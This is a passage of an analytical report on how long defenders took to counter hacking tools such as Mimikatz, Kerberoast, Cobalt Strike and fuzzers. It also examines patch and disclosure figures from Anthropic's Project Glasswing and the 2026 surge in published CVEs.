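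The default thus changed about eleven and a half years after the tool's release. Administrators can still allow RC4 for a particular service, and some will probably have to. In January, Aftring acknowledged in *What is going on with RC4 in Kerberos?* (2026) that many customers still depended on RC4.

### Techniques used on the web

Eric Butler, a software developer, released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser, in October 2010 to pressure websites that did not encrypt their traffic. Many sites encrypted only the login page. Afterwards they recognised a user by a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sent unencrypted with every request. Anyone nearby on an open wireless network could copy the cookie and use the account. Firesheep collected these cookies and listed the people whose accounts it could open.

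Facebook offered full encryption as an option three months after Firesheep's release and had turned it on for all users by the end of July 2013. By early 2017, a little over six years after Firesheep, more than half of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. Firesheep was probably only part of the reason. Google had already switched Gmail to encryption in January 2010, just after disclosing an attack on its own systems. The 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance gave websites another reason to encrypt, and from late 2015 the non-profit project Let's Encrypt gave out the necessary certificates for free.

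Exploit kits were commercial software for criminals. A kit on a web server checked each visitor's browser and its add-ons for known vulnerabilities and ran a matching exploit, without the visitor needing to click anything. One of the first, MPack, appeared in 2006. Adobe's Flash Player, which showed videos and games, became a favourite target because almost every computer had it and researchers kept finding new flaws in it.

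Google started updating Flash together with its Chrome browser in 2010, and in December 2016 Chrome began asking users before running Flash on most sites. Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would end Flash, stopped supporting it at the end of 2020 and blocked it from running in January 2021, about 14 years after MPack. This permanently removed Flash as a route of attack, but it came too late to explain most of the decline in exploit kits. Angler, one of the largest kits, had disappeared in mid-2016 after arrests in Russia, and many criminals had switched to e-mail.

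SQL injection is older than all of these tools and shows no sign of a similar end. Many websites insert whatever a visitor types into a database command. If a site does this carelessly, the visitor can type part of a command and read or change the database. People had described the problem publicly by 1998. The free program sqlmap, first released in 2006, automated finding these flaws and using them to extract data.

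Programmers could already prevent SQL injection in 2006 by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. But no vendor could switch this on for the whole web, because every programmer has to use the safe method in every query. Some toolkits made the safe method the normal way to write a query, and in 2015 the developers of PHP removed an old set of database functions that did not support it. Even so, old code stayed in use and programmers still made mistakes in new code. In 2023 a criminal group used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. By the rule for unfinished cases, this gap has been open for at least 20 years.

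### What happened to Cobalt Strike?

Cobalt Strike shows what can happen when defenders target copies of a tool but not the technique behind it. Raphael Mudge released it in 2012 for security teams that test companies by imitating attackers. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a computer the team has already broken into, carries out remote commands and helps the team reach other machines. Its vendor sold it only to approved customers, but criminals obtained unlicensed copies and removed the copy protection.

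By 2021, Mandiant was finding Cobalt Strike's Beacon implant in more than a quarter of its investigations. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families connected with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some of the attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy.

On 31 March 2023, about eleven years after Cobalt Strike's release, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra (the tool's current owner) and Health-ISAC (a healthcare security group) to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control these copies. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the three organisations could notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates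 Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) reports that police forces joined the effort from 24 to 28 June 2024, flagging 690 addresses to providers in 27 countries, and that 593 were offline by the end of that week.

Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) claims a large reduction in the unauthorised copies in circulation and says that "dwell time" in the United States fell to less than a week. Fortra attributes the shorter dwell time to faster notices to hosting companies, so the term evidently means the time until a provider removes a criminal's server. Mandiant uses the same term for the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices, and by that measure the worldwide median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

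Help Net Security reports that Beacon's share in Mandiant's investigations was 2% in 2025. The figure supports Fortra's claim that criminal use fell sharply, and it comes from a company that doesn't sell Cobalt Strike. It doesn't show how much of the fall the crackdown caused. If use had fallen in proportion to the copies in circulation, an 80% cut would have brought a share of 25% down to 5%. But the 80% covers two years and Mandiant's figures cover four, so some of the decline may have come before the court order. Security products had also become better at recognising Beacon, which gave criminals a reason to drop it even if they could still get copies.

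Attackers mostly seem to have changed tools. Beacon was still the fourth most common malware family in 2025, with only a 2% share, so no single successor can have taken the position it held in 2021. The most common family, GOLDVEIN.JAVA, came from attacks on customers of one Oracle business product. Mandiant also began tracking 714 new malware families that year. Some criminals had adopted other tools made for security testers, such as Sliver, which is free, and Brute Ratel. Others relied less on malware. Kutscher describes espionage groups that avoid detection by using functions already present in a network.

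Making attackers change tools still has some value, because they have to learn a new program and it may work less well. But a company that had learned to detect Beacon would have gained little lasting protection unless it could also recognise what intruders do with such programs.

### The intervals compared

The table gives the years from each tool's release to each stage. "Open" means many systems are still exposed, so the figure is a minimum.

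| Tool and release | First partial fix | Safer default | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMBRelay, March 2001 | 7.6 | 23.5 (Windows 11) | Open, at least 25 |
| Mimikatz, May 2011 | 2.4 | 11.3 (some editions of Windows) | Open, at least 15 |
| Kerberoast, September 2014 | Existed before the tool | 11.6 | Open, at least 12 |
| Firesheep, October 2010 | 0.3 (Facebook) | 2.8 (Facebook) | About 6 |
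| Exploit kits, 2006 | About 4 (Flash updates in Chrome) | About 10 (Chrome) | About 14 (Flash removed) |
| sqlmap, 2006 | Existed before the tool | None for the web as a whole | Open, at least 20 |
| Cobalt Strike, 2012 | About 11 (court order) | None possible | Open, at least 14, though use of the tool fell |

If we leave out Cobalt Strike and count sqlmap as at least 20 years, the median time to a safer default is a little over 11 years. The median time to wide adoption is at least 14 years. Both are far longer than the weeks or months it took for most machines to get the patch for a typical urgent flaw.

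The figures depend on which event counts as the fix. If the improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2 count as the first partial fix for SMBRelay, the time falls from 7.6 years to 3.4. The "open" entries are also hard to check. Pyle warns that audit programs may misreport whether SMB signing is required if they read the old Windows setting, because the new versions require signing even when that setting is missing.

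### Why the defaults changed so slowly

A new default can break connections to old equipment, and a few old devices can be enough to cause trouble for many customers. If a share q of devices can't work with the new setting and a company uses k of them, the chance that at least one stops working is

1 − (1 − q)^k

provided the devices fail independently. With 100 devices, the chance is 63% if 1% of devices are incompatible, and still about 10% if only one in a thousand is. A vendor that wants to avoid complaints therefore has to wait until nearly all the old devices are gone, long after most customers could have switched safely.

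Microsoft has tried to find the remaining devices before they fail. Pyle asked customers to report products that didn't support signing, and Microsoft's *Support for Audit Events to deploy SMB Server Hardening* (2025) describes new log entries to help administrators prepare their servers for it. For Kerberos, about seven months passed between the announcement and the final step. This suggests most of the delay came before Microsoft decided to act, although the change would have broken more systems in 2014.

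Compatibility with old versions of Windows can explain only a small part of that delay. The last version without AES was Windows Server 2003, and Microsoft stopped supporting it in July 2015, ten months after Kerberoast appeared. After that, the main obstacles were other manufacturers' devices and accounts that had never been given AES keys. Administrators could often create the keys by resetting an account's password, but they had to find the account first.

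A change also harms different people than leaving things alone does. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 24H2 may block connections to unsecured third-party NAS devices* warned that owners of some older storage devices and routers could lose access to their files over the network. Signing also slows copying somewhat. These users notice the loss immediately and know whom to blame. If Microsoft leaves signing off, the harm falls on whichever companies attackers later break into, and most customers never notice a difference. Murphy and Stone argue that companies spend too little on patching when others bear much of the loss, and the same argument applies to software makers.

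Microsoft's priorities can change. In 2001 it refused to break applications for the sake of security, but Pyle (2024), in *Next generation SMB in Windows Server 2025 & Windows*, put security first, performance second and compatibility third. Microsoft's *Manage changes to NTLMv1 and prevent network issues in Windows 11* (2025) announces a similar step against the oldest version of NTLM, with a stricter default in updates from 13 October 2026. By then, though, companies had also replaced most of the programs that Budd worried about, so incompatibility did less harm.

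Some makers seem to act only after serious and visible harm. In 2024 attackers broke into Ascension, a large US hospital chain. Senator Ron Wyden blamed Microsoft's continued support for the RC4 cipher and in September 2025 asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. In December Microsoft published its timetable for ending default support. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, but Microsoft had already said in October 2024 that it planned to disable RC4. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4* (2025) wrote that Ascension also had a weak administrator password and a network without internal barriers.

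Visible harm doesn't always lead to quick change, either. NotPetya caused billions of dollars in damage in 2017, partly with a technique that Mimikatz had made famous. Microsoft already offered Credential Guard as an option, but took another five years to turn it on by default. Firesheep led to faster change, perhaps because users could see their own accounts on a stranger's screen and because each website could fix the problem for its own visitors. Facebook, for example, could do so without waiting for the makers of printers and storage devices.

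### The tools that nobody remembers

The median of 11 years probably overstates how long defenders take after a typical release, because these cases are not a random sample. People remember tools such as Mimikatz partly because they kept working for so long, and a technique that stops working within a few months seldom becomes well known.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose defenders need two years to deal with 90 out of 100 tools and twelve years for the other ten, for an average of three years. If 5% of the first group and 80% of the second become famous, the famous tools will include about 4.5 quick cases and 8 slow ones, with an average of 8.4 years. Someone who studied only the famous tools would overestimate the average nearly threefold, even with every date correct.

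Lists that include less famous attacks contain some quicker cases. ADSecurity's timeline includes BadSuccessor, a technique for gaining control of a Windows network. Researchers disclosed it in May 2025, and Microsoft released a patch that August. Another technique on the timeline, reading passwords that administrators had stored in network-wide settings, became widely known in May 2012. Microsoft's patch two years later stopped administrators from storing new passwords there but did not delete existing ones. Even this timeline covers only attacks that its author considers notable, so it is still not a fair sample.

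The bias matters less for someone worried about the worst outcomes. If a new tool exploits a design that many manufacturers' products depend on, SMBRelay and Kerberoast may be better guides to it than the average tool. But such a tool is hard to recognise when it comes out. Signing already existed when SMBRelay appeared in 2001, and a forecaster who knew only that could easily have expected the problem to be solved within a few years.

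## Did fuzzing end up helping defenders more than attackers?

SATAN, Metasploit and Mimikatz all worked with known weaknesses, whereas a fuzzer finds new ones. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use it before there is a patch, while a software maker who finds it first can fix it before anyone attacks. Both can run the same fuzzer, so it is not obvious who gains more.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that fuzzers ended up helping defenders more than attackers. They expect AI models that find vulnerabilities to do the same eventually. Fuzzers have a longer record than most hacking tools, partly because one research group has been repeating the same experiment since 1988.

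### Crashing programs with random characters

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, dialled in to his office computer during a thunderstorm. Noise on the telephone line added stray characters to what he typed, and some of the programs he was using crashed. He had his students investigate.

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So describe a program called fuzz that fed other programs up to 100,000 random characters at a time. A program failed if it crashed or hung (stopped responding). They did not check whether a program's output was correct, so they could test any program without knowing what it was supposed to do. They tested 88 Unix utilities, such as editors, compilers and mail programs, and between a quarter and a third failed on each version of Unix.

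The most common cause was reading or writing past the end of a buffer. Not every such error is a vulnerability, but one of the bugs came from the same programming habit that the Morris worm had exploited in November 1988. Miller and his students published the program, the random inputs and their suggested fixes.

Some programmers had known about the problem for years. McVoy (2022) quotes Douglas McIlroy, an early Unix developer, recalling that a colleague once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the standard directory. Many crashed, but nobody felt moved to fix them. McIlroy told this anecdote decades later, but it fits what happened after Miller's study.

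### The same test, thirty years on

Miller's group repeated the experiment several times. The group's teaching chapter *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025) collects the results for Unix-like systems. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) gives the figure for Windows.

| Study | Programs tested | Share that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
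| 1990 | Utilities on commercial and university versions of Unix | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Utilities on seven commercial versions of Unix | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux and GNU utilities (both free software) | 9% and 6% |
| 2000 | Windows applications, with random mouse and keyboard events | At least 45% |
| 2006 | Mac OS X utilities | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux utilities | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS utilities | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD utilities | 19% |

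*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) reported that failure rates fell on all three commercial systems tested in both 1990 and 1995, in one case from 33% to 18%. But about 40% of the bugs from the first study remained in exactly the same form. The researchers had published the file and line number of the faulty code, and people had downloaded more than 2,000 copies of the tools and bug lists, so software makers could have fixed these bugs without running any tests.

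*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) concludes from the 2020 results that programs have at least not become more reliable. But the 2020 test was harder than the earlier ones, whose largest input was 100 kilobytes. Some programs, including three of the nine that failed on Linux, failed only on inputs of 288 kilobytes to almost 10 megabytes. Without these failures, the share of programs that failed would be 8% on Linux, about the same as in 1995, and still about 11% on macOS, compared with 7% in 2006. The lists of programs also changed between studies, so small differences mean little.

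Some of the bugs the group found in 2020 dated from 1994, so they had survived more than 25 years in programs that anyone could have fuzzed for free. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) also used the group's original tools to look for bugs in a then-current version of Linux.

These utilities are not typical of the software that attackers care about. In 1995 the group also sent random data to network services, which outsiders can reach, and crashed none of them, though it had crashed two a few years earlier. Miller and his students suspected that the utilities were neglected because there was little glory in maintaining them. The repeated experiment therefore mostly shows how long bugs last in software that gets little attention, and it can't show whether makers of browsers or web servers did better.

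### What AFL added

Purely random input often fails to get far into a program. Many programs check the beginning of a file and reject it if the format is wrong, so a random file tests little more than that check.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, uses coverage guidance. The user compiles the program being tested with extra instructions that record which parts of its code run. AFL starts with a few valid files and makes small random changes to them. If a changed file causes new code to run, AFL keeps it and changes it further. Otherwise, AFL discards it.

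Suppose a program continues only if the first four bytes of a file have particular values. Each byte can take 256 values, so a random file passes about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts. Now suppose the program checks the bytes one after another, and a guided fuzzer changes one of the four at random on each attempt. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right. When that happens, the program runs slightly further, so the fuzzer keeps the file. Getting all four right takes about 4,096 attempts on average, roughly a million times fewer than with random files.

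Coverage guidance helps less when an attack depends on a quantity. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, that appears only if a single frame contains 65,536 slices. The same code handles each slice, so raising the number from 10 to 10,000 runs almost no new code and gives a fuzzer little guidance to go higher. The flaw became exploitable when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, and fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for 16 years.

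Random testing also finds bugs that guided fuzzing still misses. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used both methods to test two versions of each of ten Linux utilities, one written by people and one by an AI model. They found ten crashes with AFL++, a guided fuzzer that succeeded AFL, and seven with random testing, and neither method found any of the other's crashes. Three of the seven were in a program that AFL++ could not test because the program needs a terminal.

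### How fuzzing became routine

Large companies started fuzzing their own products well before AFL. Microsoft fuzzed Windows 7 before releasing it in 2009, and by 2012 Google was fuzzing its Chrome browser around the clock. That was about two decades after Miller's first paper. Miller and colleagues recall that reviewers responded to the paper with hostility and insults, and that many testing specialists were still sceptical in 1995.

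Most free software projects could not afford such a programme, even though large companies depended on their code. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, showed the danger in 2014. A year later the journalist Hanno Böck showed that AFL, together with a tool that detects memory errors, could find the flaw within hours. AFL had been available for about five months when OpenSSL's developers announced Heartbleed, so attackers or defenders could have found it this way.

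In December 2016, Google started OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes important open-source software on Google's computers at no cost to the projects. When a program crashes, the service checks whether the bug is already known, reduces the input to a small example and sends the maintainers a private report. It later reruns the example to check whether their fix works. Google publishes the report after 90 days even if nobody has fixed the bug. By May 2025, according to Google, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

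*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that developers often fixed them quickly, but that people rarely requested CVE numbers for the bugs that were vulnerabilities. Companies that rely on the CVE list to decide what to patch may therefore not have known they needed to update.

Miller's group had also given away its tools and bug reports, with much less effect. One difference is that in 1990 a company had to download the tools, run them, sort the crashes and find someone responsible for each program. By the group's account, a repair could then take a year to reach customers. OSS-Fuzz does most of the sorting automatically and sends its reports directly to people who can change the code. The group noticed something similar in 1995 when it tried to explain why free software crashed less. Someone who found a bug in a GNU program could write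 to a named person, who usually answered.

Projects have to do some work before they can benefit from fuzzing. Programmers need to write a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's input to the right part of their program, and an industry report cited in the OSS-Fuzz study found that this required training. A crash also helps little if nobody can reproduce it. Another project mentioned in the study fuzzed Linux kernels and found 132 bugs, of which only 41 were reproducible.

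### Does this support Anthropic's claim?

Carlini and colleagues claim that most security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. When fuzzers were first used at large scale, they write, people feared that attackers would find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. But they say fuzzers like AFL are now essential to security work, and OSS-Fuzz protects important free software. They expect AI models to help defenders more in the end too, after a transition that may be "tumultuous" and could favour attackers at first. Anthropic used this argument to explain why it initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that such models do more good than harm.

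The OSS-Fuzz totals are good evidence that defenders gained a lot, but they don't show how many flaws are left or how much attackers gained. A fair comparison would require knowing how many flaws attackers found with fuzzers, how long they used those flaws, and how much damage they did. Carlini and colleagues give no such figures. Attackers have little reason to explain how they found a flaw, and investigators who discover a zero-day usually can't tell whether it was found with a fuzzer or by reading the code.

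Fuzzers in particular may also favour defenders. A fuzzer produces an input that crashes a program, which is often enough for a maintainer to locate the error, but an attacker still has to turn the crash into a working exploit. Murphy and Stone cite research by Ablon and Bogart, who found that this took skilled people about three weeks on average. A tool that also wrote the exploit would remove much of this advantage.

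Experts disagree about the broader claim that security tools favour defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reports that scholars have argued for decades about which side has the advantage in cyberspace, and that they lean towards attackers but have not reached a consensus. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic, because attackers could have the advantage overall even if fuzzers reduced it. Lohn also doubts that a single balance exists, since the answer may depend on whether one measures money spent, damage done or something else.

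If defenders did gain more in the long run, it took them at least several years and possibly decades. OSS-Fuzz started 26 years after Miller's first paper but only three years after AFL. The shorter interval seems more relevant to a powerful new tool, because AFL made fuzzing much more effective. But Google had by then spent years fuzzing Chrome and could reuse that system, so a defender starting from nothing in 2013 would have needed longer. Both intervals also understate how long defenders took to adapt, because they end when OSS-Fuzz started. The service covers about 1,000 projects, a small part of all free software, and does not cover the private code that companies write for themselves.

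### Why more searching might help attackers first

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe proposed a model that would explain why a tool might help attackers at first and defenders later. As Murphy and Stone summarise it, when both sides search harder for flaws, attackers benefit if little searching has been done so far, and defenders benefit if a lot has. Early on, the two sides will mostly have found different flaws, and an attacker can use any that the defender has missed. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches long enough can find nearly all of them.

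Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a 10% chance of finding any given flaw in a week of searching. They search independently, and the defender's fixes take effect immediately. If each has found a share p of the flaws, the number that only the attacker knows is on average

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Weeks of searching by each side | Share each has found | Flaws only the attacker knows |
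|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 7 | 52% | 25 |
| 22 | 90% | 9 |
| 44 | 99% | 1 |

For the first seven weeks, more searching makes the defender less safe, even though both sides search equally hard. After that, the attacker finds few flaws that the defender has not already fixed. A faster tool takes both sides through the same stages in less time. With a tool ten times as fast, the danger would peak in less than a week, before fixes that take a month could reach users.

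An average of one flaw is still unsafe, because the attacker may need only one. After 44 weeks, there is a 62% chance that the attacker knows at least one flaw the defender has missed. That chance falls below 5% only after 72 weeks.

The result also depends on the defender searching as hard as the attacker. If the attacker searches for 22 weeks and the defender for one, the attacker has about 81 flaws to choose from. Murphy and Stone fear this situation for organisations that spend little on security. OSS-Fuzz helps defenders of the software it covers, because Google does much of the searching for them.

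In practice the two searches aren't independent. If both sides run the same fuzzer on the same program, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who runs it first removes many of the flaws the attacker would have found. The attacker then has to search differently or choose software that nobody else is fuzzing. Some flaws are also much harder to find than others. An enormous amount of fuzzing missed the FFmpeg flaw, so a defender can't assume that no flaws remain just because a long search found none.

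### What if new code keeps adding flaws?

In the model, the program is fixed, but real programs change constantly. Murphy and Stone note that new features bring new flaws and that even security fixes can add some. The supply of flaws is then no longer finite, so the defender can't fix them all.

The example can be extended to cover this. Let c be the number of new flaws that programmers add each week, and r the share of the remaining flaws that each side finds in a week. A flaw stays open for about 1/r weeks before the defender finds it, so about c/r flaws are open at any time. The attacker will know about half of them, or

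c / (2r)

With one new flaw a week and r at 10%, the attacker has about five usable flaws, however long both sides have been searching. If both search twice as fast, the number falls to two or three. If programmers then write twice as much code of the same quality, it goes back up to about five.

The objection is right that defenders can't expect to reach zero by searching alone, but once they have dealt with the old flaws, more effort on both sides still helps them. The dangerous rise in the first example came from 100 flaws that nobody had looked for. A company with decades of untested code would face that rise, while one that had fuzzed its code from the start might avoid most of it. Fuzzing new code before release helps even more, because it lowers c and attackers never get to search for the flaws it finds.

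Some of the bugs that Miller's group found in 2020 had been there since the 1990s, and others were only a year or two old. Newer programming languages can prevent some of the recent bugs. The group also tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Three of these hung and none crashed.

AI may also change how many flaws new code contains. In the comparison by Shafique and colleagues, the human-written versions of the ten utilities had 19 different failures and the versions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had five. Other AI agents had repeatedly checked the AI-written programs for security problems under human supervision, so code generated from a quick request could be much worse. Three of the five failures came from older libraries that both versions used. One of these, a crash in a library for editing command lines, was still there in 2026 even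 though Miller's group had described it in its 2020 study.

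## Do AI vulnerability finders follow the earlier pattern?

A fuzzer can make a program crash, but a person still has to decide whether the crash is a vulnerability and then write an exploit or a fix. Recent AI models can do all of this, so they resemble a combined fuzzer and exploit framework that also writes patches. Their public record covers only a few months, but that is enough to start measuring how long defenders take to adapt to them, as with the older tools.

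### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company gave the model to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. About 50 partners were taking part by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The first partners build and maintain software that many other organisations use, so a fix in their code protects those organisations too.

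Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, more than ten thousand in total. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic is withholding most details until users have installed the patches, so outsiders can't yet check the total.

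Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. The firms confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by an Oracle engineer (Coopersmith, 2026). Daily Security Review mistakenly placed the ten thousand flaws from the partners' software in these projects and compared them with the 97 patches, which would mean that maintainers had fixed less than 1%. Coopersmith also pointed out that Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers,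 who may still be keeping it secret.

### Why maintainers fixed so few

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Some had fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for those patches and had probably missed some. Many maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, partly because other people were sending them worthless AI-generated ones, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

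The later figures help test these reasons. The table combines counts from Anthropic (2026) with counts that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, collected for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
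| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By November, the 90 days had long passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that first group, maintainers would have patched only 39% of it after another 164 days. The half-life from report to patch would then be more than five months, and longer still if some of the patches fixed later reports. Excluding false and duplicate reports could bring the half-life below five months, but only if they made up more than a fifth of the first group, even assuming that every patch went to that group. The 90-day window therefore explains little of the shortfall by November, and the remaining explanations are unannounced patches and overloaded maintainers.

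Anthropic also wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average can only cover those 75. Leaving out the other 455 makes maintainers look much faster than they were.

### VulnCheck's doubts

Garrity has repeatedly checked Anthropic's claims since April, when VulnCheck found 40 CVE records that credited Anthropic's researchers but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. Since then, he has mainly objected that Anthropic's own figures disagree with each other. Besides the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), he found only 27 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 with published advisories. In September,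 the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and the dashboard listed 421.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his November count of 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It describes the 217 as less than 0.5% of all candidates, but the correct figure is 0.6%, and most candidates had never reached a maintainer.

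The ledger had another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Adding the 217 gives 5,083 reports, almost exactly the dashboard's 5,087, so about 400 of the flaws Anthropic counts as patched probably still appear in the ledger as unfixed. Some delay is normal, since Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details. But Anthropic had already counted 421 patches by early September, and two months later the ledger listed only about half that many flaws as fixed, so the wait can't be the whole explanation.

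Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms are real, because the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this percentage includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. It therefore measures whether reported bugs exist, and is a poor guide to how many new vulnerabilities a maintainer should expect. It also excludes the 3,225 of 5,087 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the firms' review.

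Duplicates also account for most of the apparent drop in that last number. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. It then stopped counting flaws it had reported twice. Adding the 1,654 duplicates back to the 3,225 gives 4,879.

Maintainers' experience supports some of Garrity's criticism. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Anthropic's partners relied on the model's ratings and these were equally inflated, about 5,600 of their ten thousand flaws would be serious, which is still a very large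 number for one month.

VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities they can ignore, so it has an interest in playing those vulnerabilities down. Still, Garrity's counts come from Anthropic's own records, and he accepts that AI tools are good at finding flaws. His criticism is mainly about how many of those flaws have been fixed.

### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities

The CVE list shows how much work all finders together have created. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the list grew by more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026. That was more than double the 2025 total, as *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) also notes. Trend Micro (2026) puts the 2025 total at 48,185, then a record.

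Forecasts of the number of published vulnerabilities (CVEs) in 2026 were far too low. In February, FIRST, the association of incident response teams, predicted 43,757 for the year. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gave a revised figure of 65,632, which the actual count passed well before the end of the year.

AI does not explain the whole rise. Gamblin attributes almost all of the excess in the first four months to two organisations that greatly expanded their reporting. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) mentions that GitHub and VulnCheck had been cataloguing more flaws, including old ones. Epoch AI (2026) describes an earlier distortion of this kind. In 2024 Linux developers began assigning their own CVE numbers and gave them to thousands of bug fixes they had copied into older versions.

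The growth after April is harder to explain by changes in record-keeping. Poleg (2026) counts 9,919 new records in July, up from 3,933 a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) gives a total of 45,207 by late July, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) gives about 95,000 by the second week of November. If the two totals cover the same kind of record, people published more flaws in those three to four months than in the nearly seven months before.

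The number of flaws fixed in software makers' own releases also rose sharply, and makers have little reason to pad these counts with old flaws. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in July, compared with 309 in July 2025. The real increase is larger, because Oracle has since switched from quarterly to monthly releases, so the earlier figure covered three months of work. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in a similar update a year before. Microsoft fixed 642 in July, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025.

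FIRST's forecasters expected people who maintain code to have roughly twice as much work in 2026, rather than ten times as much, and teams that only install patches to see little change. For example, an administrator usually installs Microsoft's monthly fixes as a single update, however many it contains.

A larger update has more that can go wrong, though. If each fix has a small, independent chance f of breaking something important, an update with n fixes does so with probability

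1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is one in 10,000, the risk is about 1% for 100 fixes and 10% for 1,100. These numbers are invented, but they show why administrators may want to test large updates for longer even as attackers get faster. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that a Microsoft update in April made some domain controllers restart repeatedly. Microsoft issued a repair on 19 April. The article does not link the fault to haste or AI, so the incident is an example of the harm a bad patch can do but is not evidence that AI has made patches worse.

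The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has already had to cut back its analysis of software flaws. It used to add details such as severity to most records in its vulnerability database, including over 42,000 in 2025. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to those in critical or federal software. Companies that relied on the institute's analysis must assess many of the other flaws themselves.

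### Are attackers using more of these flaws?

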